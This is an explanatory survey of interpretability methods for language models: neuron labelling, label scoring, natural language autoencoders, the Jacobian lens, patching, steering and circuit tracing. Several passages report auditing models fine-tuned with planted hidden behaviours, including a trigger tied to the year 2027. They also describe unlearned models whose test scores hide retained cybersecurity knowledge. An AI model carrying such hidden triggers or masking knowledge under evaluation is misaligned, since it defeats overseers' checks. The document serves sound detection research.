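Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

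To find out how many neurons matter at once, the team kept only the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, in each layer and on each token, and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 percent.

Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier parts of the model drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, then grouped the neuron's firings into modes, or kinds of use. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for the great majority of their effect. Others had a few, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, but the modes were usually few enough to write down. *NeuronScope* (2026) takes a related approach, using several language-model agents to separate a neuron's different patterns before explaining them. Its explanations matched the neurons'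 activations better than single-pass explanations did.

To test the written descriptions, they gave them to a judge model and set it three tasks:

| Task for the judge model | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95 percent correct | Random text |
| Simulate the neuron's activation on each token | Recovered 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron | The most that any simulation could have restored |
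| Write text that makes the neuron fire | Stronger firing than the team had ever observed | A corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The prediction test is the easiest of these. Random text rarely has anything to do with a particular neuron, so a vague description can pass. The description "Western US states" would probably do almost as well as "Colorado". Passages about Utah and Wyoming would make the test much harder.

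Simulation is a harder test because the judge must predict roughly how strongly the neuron fires each time for the model to recover. But the 73 percent figure applies only to strong activations. The writing test is good evidence that a description names something that drives the neuron, though other inputs might drive it too.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, re-examined the three old objections by looking at the neuron's output side, the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. They interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which matches a vector to the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

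Researchers studying how neurons respond to unrelated inputs found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it adds "John" each time, so its output makes sense even though its inputs look unrelated. This makes the neuron easier to understand but no better as a detector, because anyone who used it to find discussions of the Gospels would also find text about password crackers.

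To test whether meanings change between layers, researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers. Most of the moved outputs still raised the probability of words for the original concept.

The objection about facts still partly holds. 新智元 reports that for 15 of 18 test facts, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove the fact. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so parts of it could be read from them. When the researchers intervened on the neurons that helped the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model replaced García Márquez with Borges, another Latin American writer who fitted the remaining clues. The researchers suggest that some hallucinations arise this way, when a model lacks a fact and gives a plausible substitute.

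### Neurons at work in safety tasks

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automatic descriptions and their Jacobian lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering directions, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore a reasonable choice for someone who lacks the labelled examples needed to train a classifier, which would be the better option.

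The auditing experiment used 68 LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that change a model's behaviour. Fifty-eight contained a hidden behaviour, such as a planted false fact, and 10 were clean controls. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools, without knowing what the model had learned. It identified the hidden behaviour in 40 percent of audits when it could see only the model's outputs, 61 percent when it could also push the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75 percent when it had neuron readings as well.

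One adapter made a model talk about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, yet the auditor with neuron readings found it all three times. This is an advantage of examining a model's internals, but the neurons' own contribution was 14 points, from 61 to 75 percent. None of the toolsets included an SAE, so the experiment doesn't show whether a user should choose SAE features or neurons.

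Shone and Dunlap also examined 23 models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. On 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, some of the models scored close to 25 percent, the rate for guessing among four answers. But when the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

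That result can be found without examining neurons, but neurons helped to explain what had happened to the knowledge. In some models, cybersecurity text acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted the model's computation. In others, the model seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the output. In several models with about 460,000 neurons each, restoring a few dozen to their earlier state made some suppressed answers the model's top choice again. A safety team that checked only the test score would have passed some of these models.

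### The objections

The news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting cites three critics of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

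Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Tigges and colleagues later published measurements that partly address Potts's comment. They don't address Hilton's, because someone could correctly label every neuron in a model and still not know how the neurons work together to produce a plan or a lie.

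The most detailed challenge comes from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which repeats the sparsity test on 23 open models. It fixes the allowed rise in loss at the same 2.9 percent and measures how many neurons each model has to keep per token. In Gemma 3, the necessary share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of dense models, which have no separate experts, follow the same pattern:

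| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Goodfire's headline figure of 7.8 percent also excludes the neurons in the model's shared expert, which processes every token. The team did not silence any of those neurons, and counting them, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12 percent were enough.

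These findings are consistent with the claim that individual neurons are readable, since a large model may use more readable neurons at once. But they weaken the hope that sparsity alone will make large models manageable, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for every token. A planned follow-up will test the 90 percent figure.

testingthewaters objects that the results depend on the text used to get them. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on the inputs that matter most for safety, such as jailbreaks, system prompts, nonsense, or patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt. The post proposes a simple standard, which is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would.

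Other researchers think the answer differs between parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, around 460,000 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. If she is right, neurons are the natural units for studying MLP layers, but studying the residual stream still requires a dictionary or something like it.

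Even if the units were perfect, some connections between them would still be misleading. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), who still treat neurons as polysemantic, explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that components communicate through the narrow residual stream. As a result, the weights can show a strong connection between two components that never interact on real text. A user who reads a circuit straight from the weights may therefore find links that the model never uses.

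Goodfire has a commercial interest in this debate because it sells interpretability tools built on its research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a good reason to want replications by people who don't work at Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap's results, which come from different tests, provide some independent support.

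### What each choice costs

Training a dictionary for each layer takes GPU time, and the user then has to consider absorption, hedging and the random seed. Replacing the model's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions also makes the model less capable. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Newer SAEs may do better. However, a dictionary can cover the residual stream, including what attention has written there, and it gives a fairly short list of active features for each token.

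Neurons need no extra training, and everyone who studies a given model works with the same units. They also make it easy to compare a model with its fine-tuned version, neuron by neuron, which is how Shone and Dunlap looked for hidden behaviours. But they give a much longer list for each token. The 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model come to about 4,600 per layer, while the SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active latents on an average token. This comparison overstates the SAEs' advantage, because they left up to a third of the variation unexplained. Neurons also cover only the MLP layers, and their automatic labels can miss what they add to the output.

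A fair comparison would use one model, allow both methods the same rise in loss, and count how many neurons or features each needs. Raters who don't know which method produced each description would test the descriptions on near misses and unfamiliar text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully decomposing models to research that could help safety work within about 18 months. By that standard, the most useful experiment would be a more direct test that repeats the 68-adapter audit with one auditor using neurons and another using a good SAE, to see which finds more.

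## Describing in words what a feature or activation represents

There are far too many latents or neurons to inspect by hand, so an auditor mostly reads labels. In automated interpretation, one language model writes a label for each unit from a handful of passages, and another model scores the label.

### How a unit gets its label

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical procedure for labeling a unit. Researchers take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They record the unit's activation on every token and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. They then show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, along with the rescaled values, ask it when the unit fires, and use its answer as the label.

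To score the label, they give it to GPT-3.5 with ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random. GPT-3.5 has to predict the unit's activation on each token. This is simulation scoring, and the score is the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the predicted ones $\hat{a}_t$ over all the tokens in the test:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

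The bars mark averages. A score of 1 means the two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The scale doesn't matter, so predicting half the real value everywhere still gives a score of 1.

Simulation takes a lot of compute and, according to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), needs a fairly large language model to give useful results. In detection scoring, the model has the easier task of judging whether the unit fires anywhere in a passage. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, uses 14 passages per latent: ten random ones, the two with the strongest activations, and two more sampled with a bias toward stronger activations.

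Fuzzing tests a label by marking some tokens in each passage and checking whether the label describes them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends using it with detection, because a label can name the right tokens but miss the context. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers, and its label is "the word 'bank'". The label would do well on fuzzing, but in a detection test it would wrongly predict that the latent fires in passages about money.

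### Two labels for one latent

The Golden Gate Bridge latent also fired weakly on some other San Francisco landmarks. The invented counts below, for 1,000 passages, show how much the choice of label can depend on those weak activations.

| Subject of the passage | Passages | Latent fires | Latent fires strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | 50 | 48 | 44 |
| Another San Francisco landmark | 100 | 40 | 1 |
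| Anything else | 850 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 45 |

*Group-SAE* (2024) describes detection scoring as a way to learn about a label's precision and recall. Precision is the share of passages fitting the label that make the latent fire. Recall is the share of the latent's firings that the label covers. If a latent fires only on passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, the label "San Francisco landmarks" would have high recall but lower precision, because it also fits passages about other landmarks.

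| Label | Firings counted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Golden Gate Bridge" | All | 48/50 = 96% | 48/100 = 48% |
| "San Francisco landmarks" | All | 88/150 = 59% | 88/100 = 88% |
| "Golden Gate Bridge" | Strong only | 44/50 = 88% | 44/45 = 98% |
| "San Francisco landmarks" | Strong only | 45/150 = 30% | 45/45 = 100% |

The broad label has the higher F1 when every firing counts (0.70 against 0.64), but the narrow label does when only strong firings count (0.93 against 0.46). A model that saw only the five strongest passages would almost certainly write "Golden Gate Bridge". If someone then used the latent to detect passages about the bridge, 52 of its 100 firings would be on passages about something else. A better label would mention both the bridge and the weaker response to other landmarks, or the user could raise the threshold.

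Random test passages can hide the difference between these descriptions, as they could for the Colorado neuron. On the 45 strong firings and 45 random web passages unrelated to California, "Golden Gate Bridge" classifies 89 correctly, while "San Francisco landmarks" and even "places in California" classify all 90 correctly.

Tests with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages also overstate a label's precision, which is the share of passages fitting the label in which the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires in one passage in 1,000, and its label fits all of those passages and 1 percent of the rest. In a test with equal numbers of each, precision is about 99 percent. In a million ordinary passages, the label fits 1,000 passages where the latent fires and 9,990 where it doesn't, so precision is about 9 percent.

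### What goes wrong with labels and their scores

To avoid labels that fit only the strongest activations, researchers can sample passages across the full range. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* tested labels this way and found that transcoder labels stayed more accurate on weak activations than SAE labels did. A single score computed from top passages would not have shown this difference.

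Explanations also depend on the dataset used to find the top activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, credits Bolukbasi and colleagues with showing this in 2021. A bridge latent's strongest passages might suggest "San Francisco tourism" in a collection of travel blogs and "suspension bridges" in a collection of engineering reports, and each label could fit its own dataset well.

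Scores are unstable for similar reasons. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. Together these choices changed the scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia 160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59 percent of the variance, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 percent. The ten best-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable measure overall. Fuzzing scores for individual latents were unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed.

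Some variation between collections is legitimate because, for example, a latent may respond only to computer code. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections. Most of this variation was not visible in average scores, so anyone who picks individual latents by score should repeat the test on a second sample.

Chen also found that some tests can be passed without reading the label. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens its fuzzing tests marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks for 500 latents in GPT-2 Small. Passages where the latent fired had 1.9 marks on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule that used only the number of marks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage) of 0.969, while the language models that were given the labels scored 0.838. The rule depended on information about how many marks the non-firing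 passages carried, but a version without that information still beat the language models on 500 new latents, by 0.902 to 0.844.

OpenAI's simulation tests for GPT-2 XL neurons leaked information about the activations in a different way, because the files listed the five strongest passages first. Predictions from a rule that used only this order had a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels.

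The language models in the fuzzing tests did not seem to be exploiting the mark counts, and Chen does not claim that published rankings of latents are wrong. The labels also contain real information. On ordinary text cut at random points, one scoring model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations, and this correlation fell to 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels. Chen advises reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get without using the label, which seems an easy precaution.

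Even an accurate label may describe only half of what a unit does, as with the neuron whose description left out the "John" it adds to the output. Chen cites 2023 work by Huang and colleagues showing that an explanation can earn a high simulation score and still miss the unit's causal role. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent by both the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes, including indirect effects through later parts of the model. Other methods base labels on what happens when researchers activate a latent, and score the labels on how well they predict the effects of steering.

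A label on its own is only a hypothesis about what a unit detects. If the label scores well on new text that includes near misses, that is evidence that the unit fires on what the label describes in text of that kind. Showing what the unit influences, or by what mechanism, requires changing the unit. Good labels also can't show that the dictionary is complete, because labels exist only for the units in it. Nor does a good score show that an SAE latent is a true feature, since, as Chen notes, SAEs with random directions can score nearly as well as trained ones.

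### Natural language autoencoders

Unit labels summarise many inputs, but users often want to know what one activation represents at one point in a conversation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes a description of that single activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer (AV), turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor (AR), sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. The loss is the average squared error:

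$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2\right], \quad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because its words are randomly sampled and gradients can't pass through sampling. For each activation, the verbalizer writes one or more descriptions, and training makes those that allow an accurate reconstruction more likely.

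This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The verbalizer could in principle write in a code that only the reconstructor learns to decode. An untrained verbalizer also produces nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and writes what a language model might be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

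The warm start brings explained variance to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6 to 0.8. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its earlier writing. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs began producing garbled text even as explained variance rose. To check whether the finished NLAs used a private code, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

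The explanations still contain many false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an explanation may wrongly claim that the text mentions a particular king. The researchers checked claims about the input text and found that those about broad themes were right more often than those about names or quotations. Most false claims were related to the passage. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although the explanations became more informative.

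An explanation can contain a false detail and still allow good reconstruction. If "a Korean king" and the name of the wrong king lead the reconstructor to nearly the same activation, the loss barely penalises the mistake. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. Repetition is a more practical guide, because claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Users can look for repeated themes and check specific details against the prompt.

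These checks cover only claims about the text. There is no known answer against which to check a claim that the model "suspects a test", and this is the kind of claim that interests auditors most. The verbalizer is a language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. An SAE's encoder is much less able to do this because it is a simple calculation.

The team found evidence that some explanations describe information the model uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". The team took the explanation of the model's activation at the end of the first line and changed rabbits to mice and carrots to cheese. They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse"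 and "house".

That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common, even though the edit didn't name an answer. This effect, unlike the explanation alone, is evidence that what the explanation described influenced the model's answer to that prompt.

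NLAs also take a lot of compute. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs. Explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens, so the team considers it impractical to run NLAs on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic has used NLAs in audits, mainly to suggest hypotheses for other methods to test.

### The Jacobian lens

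The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives a ranked list of single tokens instead of sentences, and takes far less compute. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced it to find the words an activation disposes a model to say, immediately or later.

Suppose a researcher slightly changes one number in the residual stream at a middle layer. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities, with an entry for how much each final number changes when each middle-layer number does. The researchers average the tables over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

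$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \geq t,\,\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ is the position of the change, and $t'$ is the position where its effect appears. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual final step:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

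The norm rescales the result, the matrix $W_U$ converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over prompts matters because an activation might lead to a word in one context for reasons specific to that context. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens, an older method that treats a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer. The two methods agree near the end of the model, but the J-lens output becomes readable at earlier layers.

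In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. At successive layers, the lens gave "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", none of which appeared in the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport, and the lens gave "Soccer" just before it answered. When the researchers replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88 percent of trials after such swaps.

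A J-lens reading is closer to a claim about influence than an ordinary label is, because it is derived from the effects of activations on outputs. But those effects are averaged over other prompts, and only an intervention such as the soccer swap can test the influence on a particular prompt. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them. He expects it to miss some concepts and indicate others that are absent. His team reproduced several of the Anthropic paper's findings on Qwen3.6 27B using only 25 prompts.

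The original J-lens gives noisy readings in roughly the first third of the layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* attributes this to errors that accumulate as the calculation works backwards from the end of the model. The R-lens treats some nonlinear steps, such as the factor that rescales the residual stream, as fixed during that calculation. On a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared in the R-lens readings at layer 2 and in the J-lens readings at layer 14. The R-lens's advantage tended to grow with model size and was absent on the smallest models.

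Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a further version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the noisy groups. It also includes the R-lens changes. In the team's preliminary tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens.

Evidence from small models is less encouraging. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens recovered the model's next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. This is a limited test, because predicting the next token is not the J-lens's main purpose, but the result is a reason to check the lens on each new model.

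The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, which the reader has to combine. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) addresses this with Concept Lens, which uses the top tokens and the prompt to propose phrases such as "black hole", then compares the model's representation of each phrase with the activation. On 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts for each of five models, the correct phrase reached the top ten 36.6 percent of the time with the J-lens and 54.5 percent with the R-lens. When the researchers added the correct phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80 to 99 percent of cases. Most failures therefore came from not proposing the right phrase, which is less of a problem for a user who already has a phrase to test.

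A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate to one another, such as whether "spider", "legs" and "eight" belong to one thought or several. And the words account for only a small part of the activation. When Anthropic's researchers approximated each activation with a combination of at most about 25 token directions, they captured no more than 10 percent of its variation at any layer. That small part matters a great deal for what the model can report, but much of the model's processing takes place outside it.

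The lens can miss information that the model is clearly using. When the researchers asked Claude to continue a passage in the past tense, it chose a suitable word, but "past" did not appear in the readings. "Past" appeared only when they asked when the events took place. The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour could be just as hard to see if training had made it automatic.

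## Testing whether features cause behaviour and tracing circuits

To find out whether a unit affects a model's behaviour, a researcher has to change the unit and run the model again. Ablation removes the unit's contribution, patching replaces its activation with one from another input, and steering sets its activation to a chosen strength. These tests support different conclusions. To learn how groups of units work together, researchers trace circuits, which are small sets of units and connections that account for one behaviour.

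### Ablation

The simplest ablation sets a unit's activation to zero. This suits an SAE latent, which is zero on most tokens. A neuron may rarely be zero, so zeroing it can put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text, and any damage may come from that unusual state. Mean ablation instead sets the unit to its average over a dataset, which removes whatever was specific to the current input.

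If ablating a unit changes the output, the model depended on that unit for that input. If the output stays the same, the unit may still matter. Suppose two units both indicate that Dallas is in Texas, and a later unit needs only one of them. Ablating either one alone has no effect, but ablating both removes the answer, so a researcher who tests units one at a time would wrongly dismiss both. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) often saw several mechanisms contribute to an answer in parallel, and they point out that a mechanism can be important without being strictly necessary.

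### Patching

Patching uses a pair of prompts. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should be completed with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes the correct answer "John". The researcher runs the model on the altered prompt, copies one unit's activation into a run on the original prompt, and checks whether the answer moves from "Mary" towards "John". If it does, the unit carries information that distinguishes the two prompts and can change the answer.

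*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) bases its tests on patching because the patched unit only takes values it has on real inputs, although the combination of old and new values may still be unusual. The result also depends on the second prompt. If that prompt replaces one of the two names with a random name, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than whether it chooses correctly between the two people in the sentence.

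Patching can also test a hypothesis about an intermediate step. To add 17 and 25, a person carries a one from the units column to the tens column. Adding 30 and 47 involves no carrying. If a model also carries, copying only its "carry" signal from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32. An answer of 77 would mean the patch had copied the whole result of the other sum. An answer of 32 is much better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because the hypothesis predicts that particular wrong answer.

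### Steering

The experiment that made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge was an example of steering. Steering can prove that a unit influences the output, but not that the model normally uses that unit. A strong intervention may work through connections that ordinary activations never use, and in synthetic tests some latents steer the output but have no effect when ablated.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over how much this matters. Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions could activate "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent the model's mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation could still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour. Both points can be true, since someone who wants to control a model may not care whether it normally uses the same pathways.

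Steering is more informative when it works only where the hypothesis predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a couplet by Claude 3.5 Haiku whose first line ends with "grab it" and whose second ends with "rabbit". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. When the team suppressed them and activated a unit for "green", the prediction for the final word changed only if they intervened at the line break. If the "green" unit simply made the word "green" more likely, it should also have worked later in the line. The team found units for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

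### How circuit tracing works

A proposed circuit describes a mechanism in terms of units and the connections between them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, mentions an alternative from the 1990s, which described recurrent networks as machines moving between a fixed set of states. Circuits now get most of the attention, and Anthropic's method of tracing them starts with transcoders.

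Ameisen and colleagues replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstructed output of layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from all the latents so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

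Here $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of latent activations at layer $\ell'$, and each $W$ holds the directions that those latents write to layer $\ell$. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, about 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 22 percent. When a smaller, 18-layer model ran entirely on its transcoder, its top prediction for the next token matched the original model's in half of the cases, on a test set that excluded the easiest predictions.

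That is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so the team makes two corrections for each prompt. They add back the difference between the real and reconstructed MLP outputs as "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. The corrected model reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt, but it may reach it in a different way.

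With these parts frozen, the effect of one latent on another is simple multiplication:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source latent, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target. If a "Dallas" latent has an activation of 3 and a connection strength of 0.5 to a "Texas" latent, it contributes 1.5 to the Texas latent's input. The contributions to a latent add up to its total input, and the latent fires if the total passes its threshold. An attribution graph shows these contributions as lines between nodes.

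Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so the next step is pruning. A latent may affect the answer only through several others, which means that its direct line to the output is a poor measure of its importance. The team makes the contributions positive, rescales them so that those entering each node add up to 1, and puts them in a matrix $N$. The total influence along paths of every length is then:

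$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

$N$ covers direct connections, $N^2$ covers two-step paths, and so on. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent.

A pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes, which researchers group by hand. On a prompt asking for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers treated the three latents as one group. None of the automated methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed. The last step is to change the groups in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

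### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to this answer in the graph. On the first, the model works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas. "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, "capital" latents activate a group that promotes naming a capital, and these two groups together promote "Austin". The second route is a memorised link from Dallas to Austin that does not pass through Texas.

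The team chose the labels and groups before running any interventions. They then suppressed each group in the original model by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the group for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened the group for naming a capital and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When the team suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model no longer gave one.

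They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the corresponding "California" latents. When they suppressed "Texas" in the original prompt and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from saying "Austin", but few would make it name the capital of the substituted state. The swap doesn't measure how much of the usual answer comes from that step and how much from the shortcut. Pushing a group of latents below zero is also a stronger change than removing it, so these experiments can overstate what the model would lose without it.

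Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the intervention holds the altered values in place up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and checked only the direction of the effects on whole groups.

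Their broader tests depended less on such choices. Across pairs of latents, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating one latent on the other. They also made the same changes in the original model and its replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers, so a single connection in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain of them.

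An experiment on addition shows that a simple explanation can fit the result of one intervention but not another. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

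### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those describe only a small fraction of what the model did.

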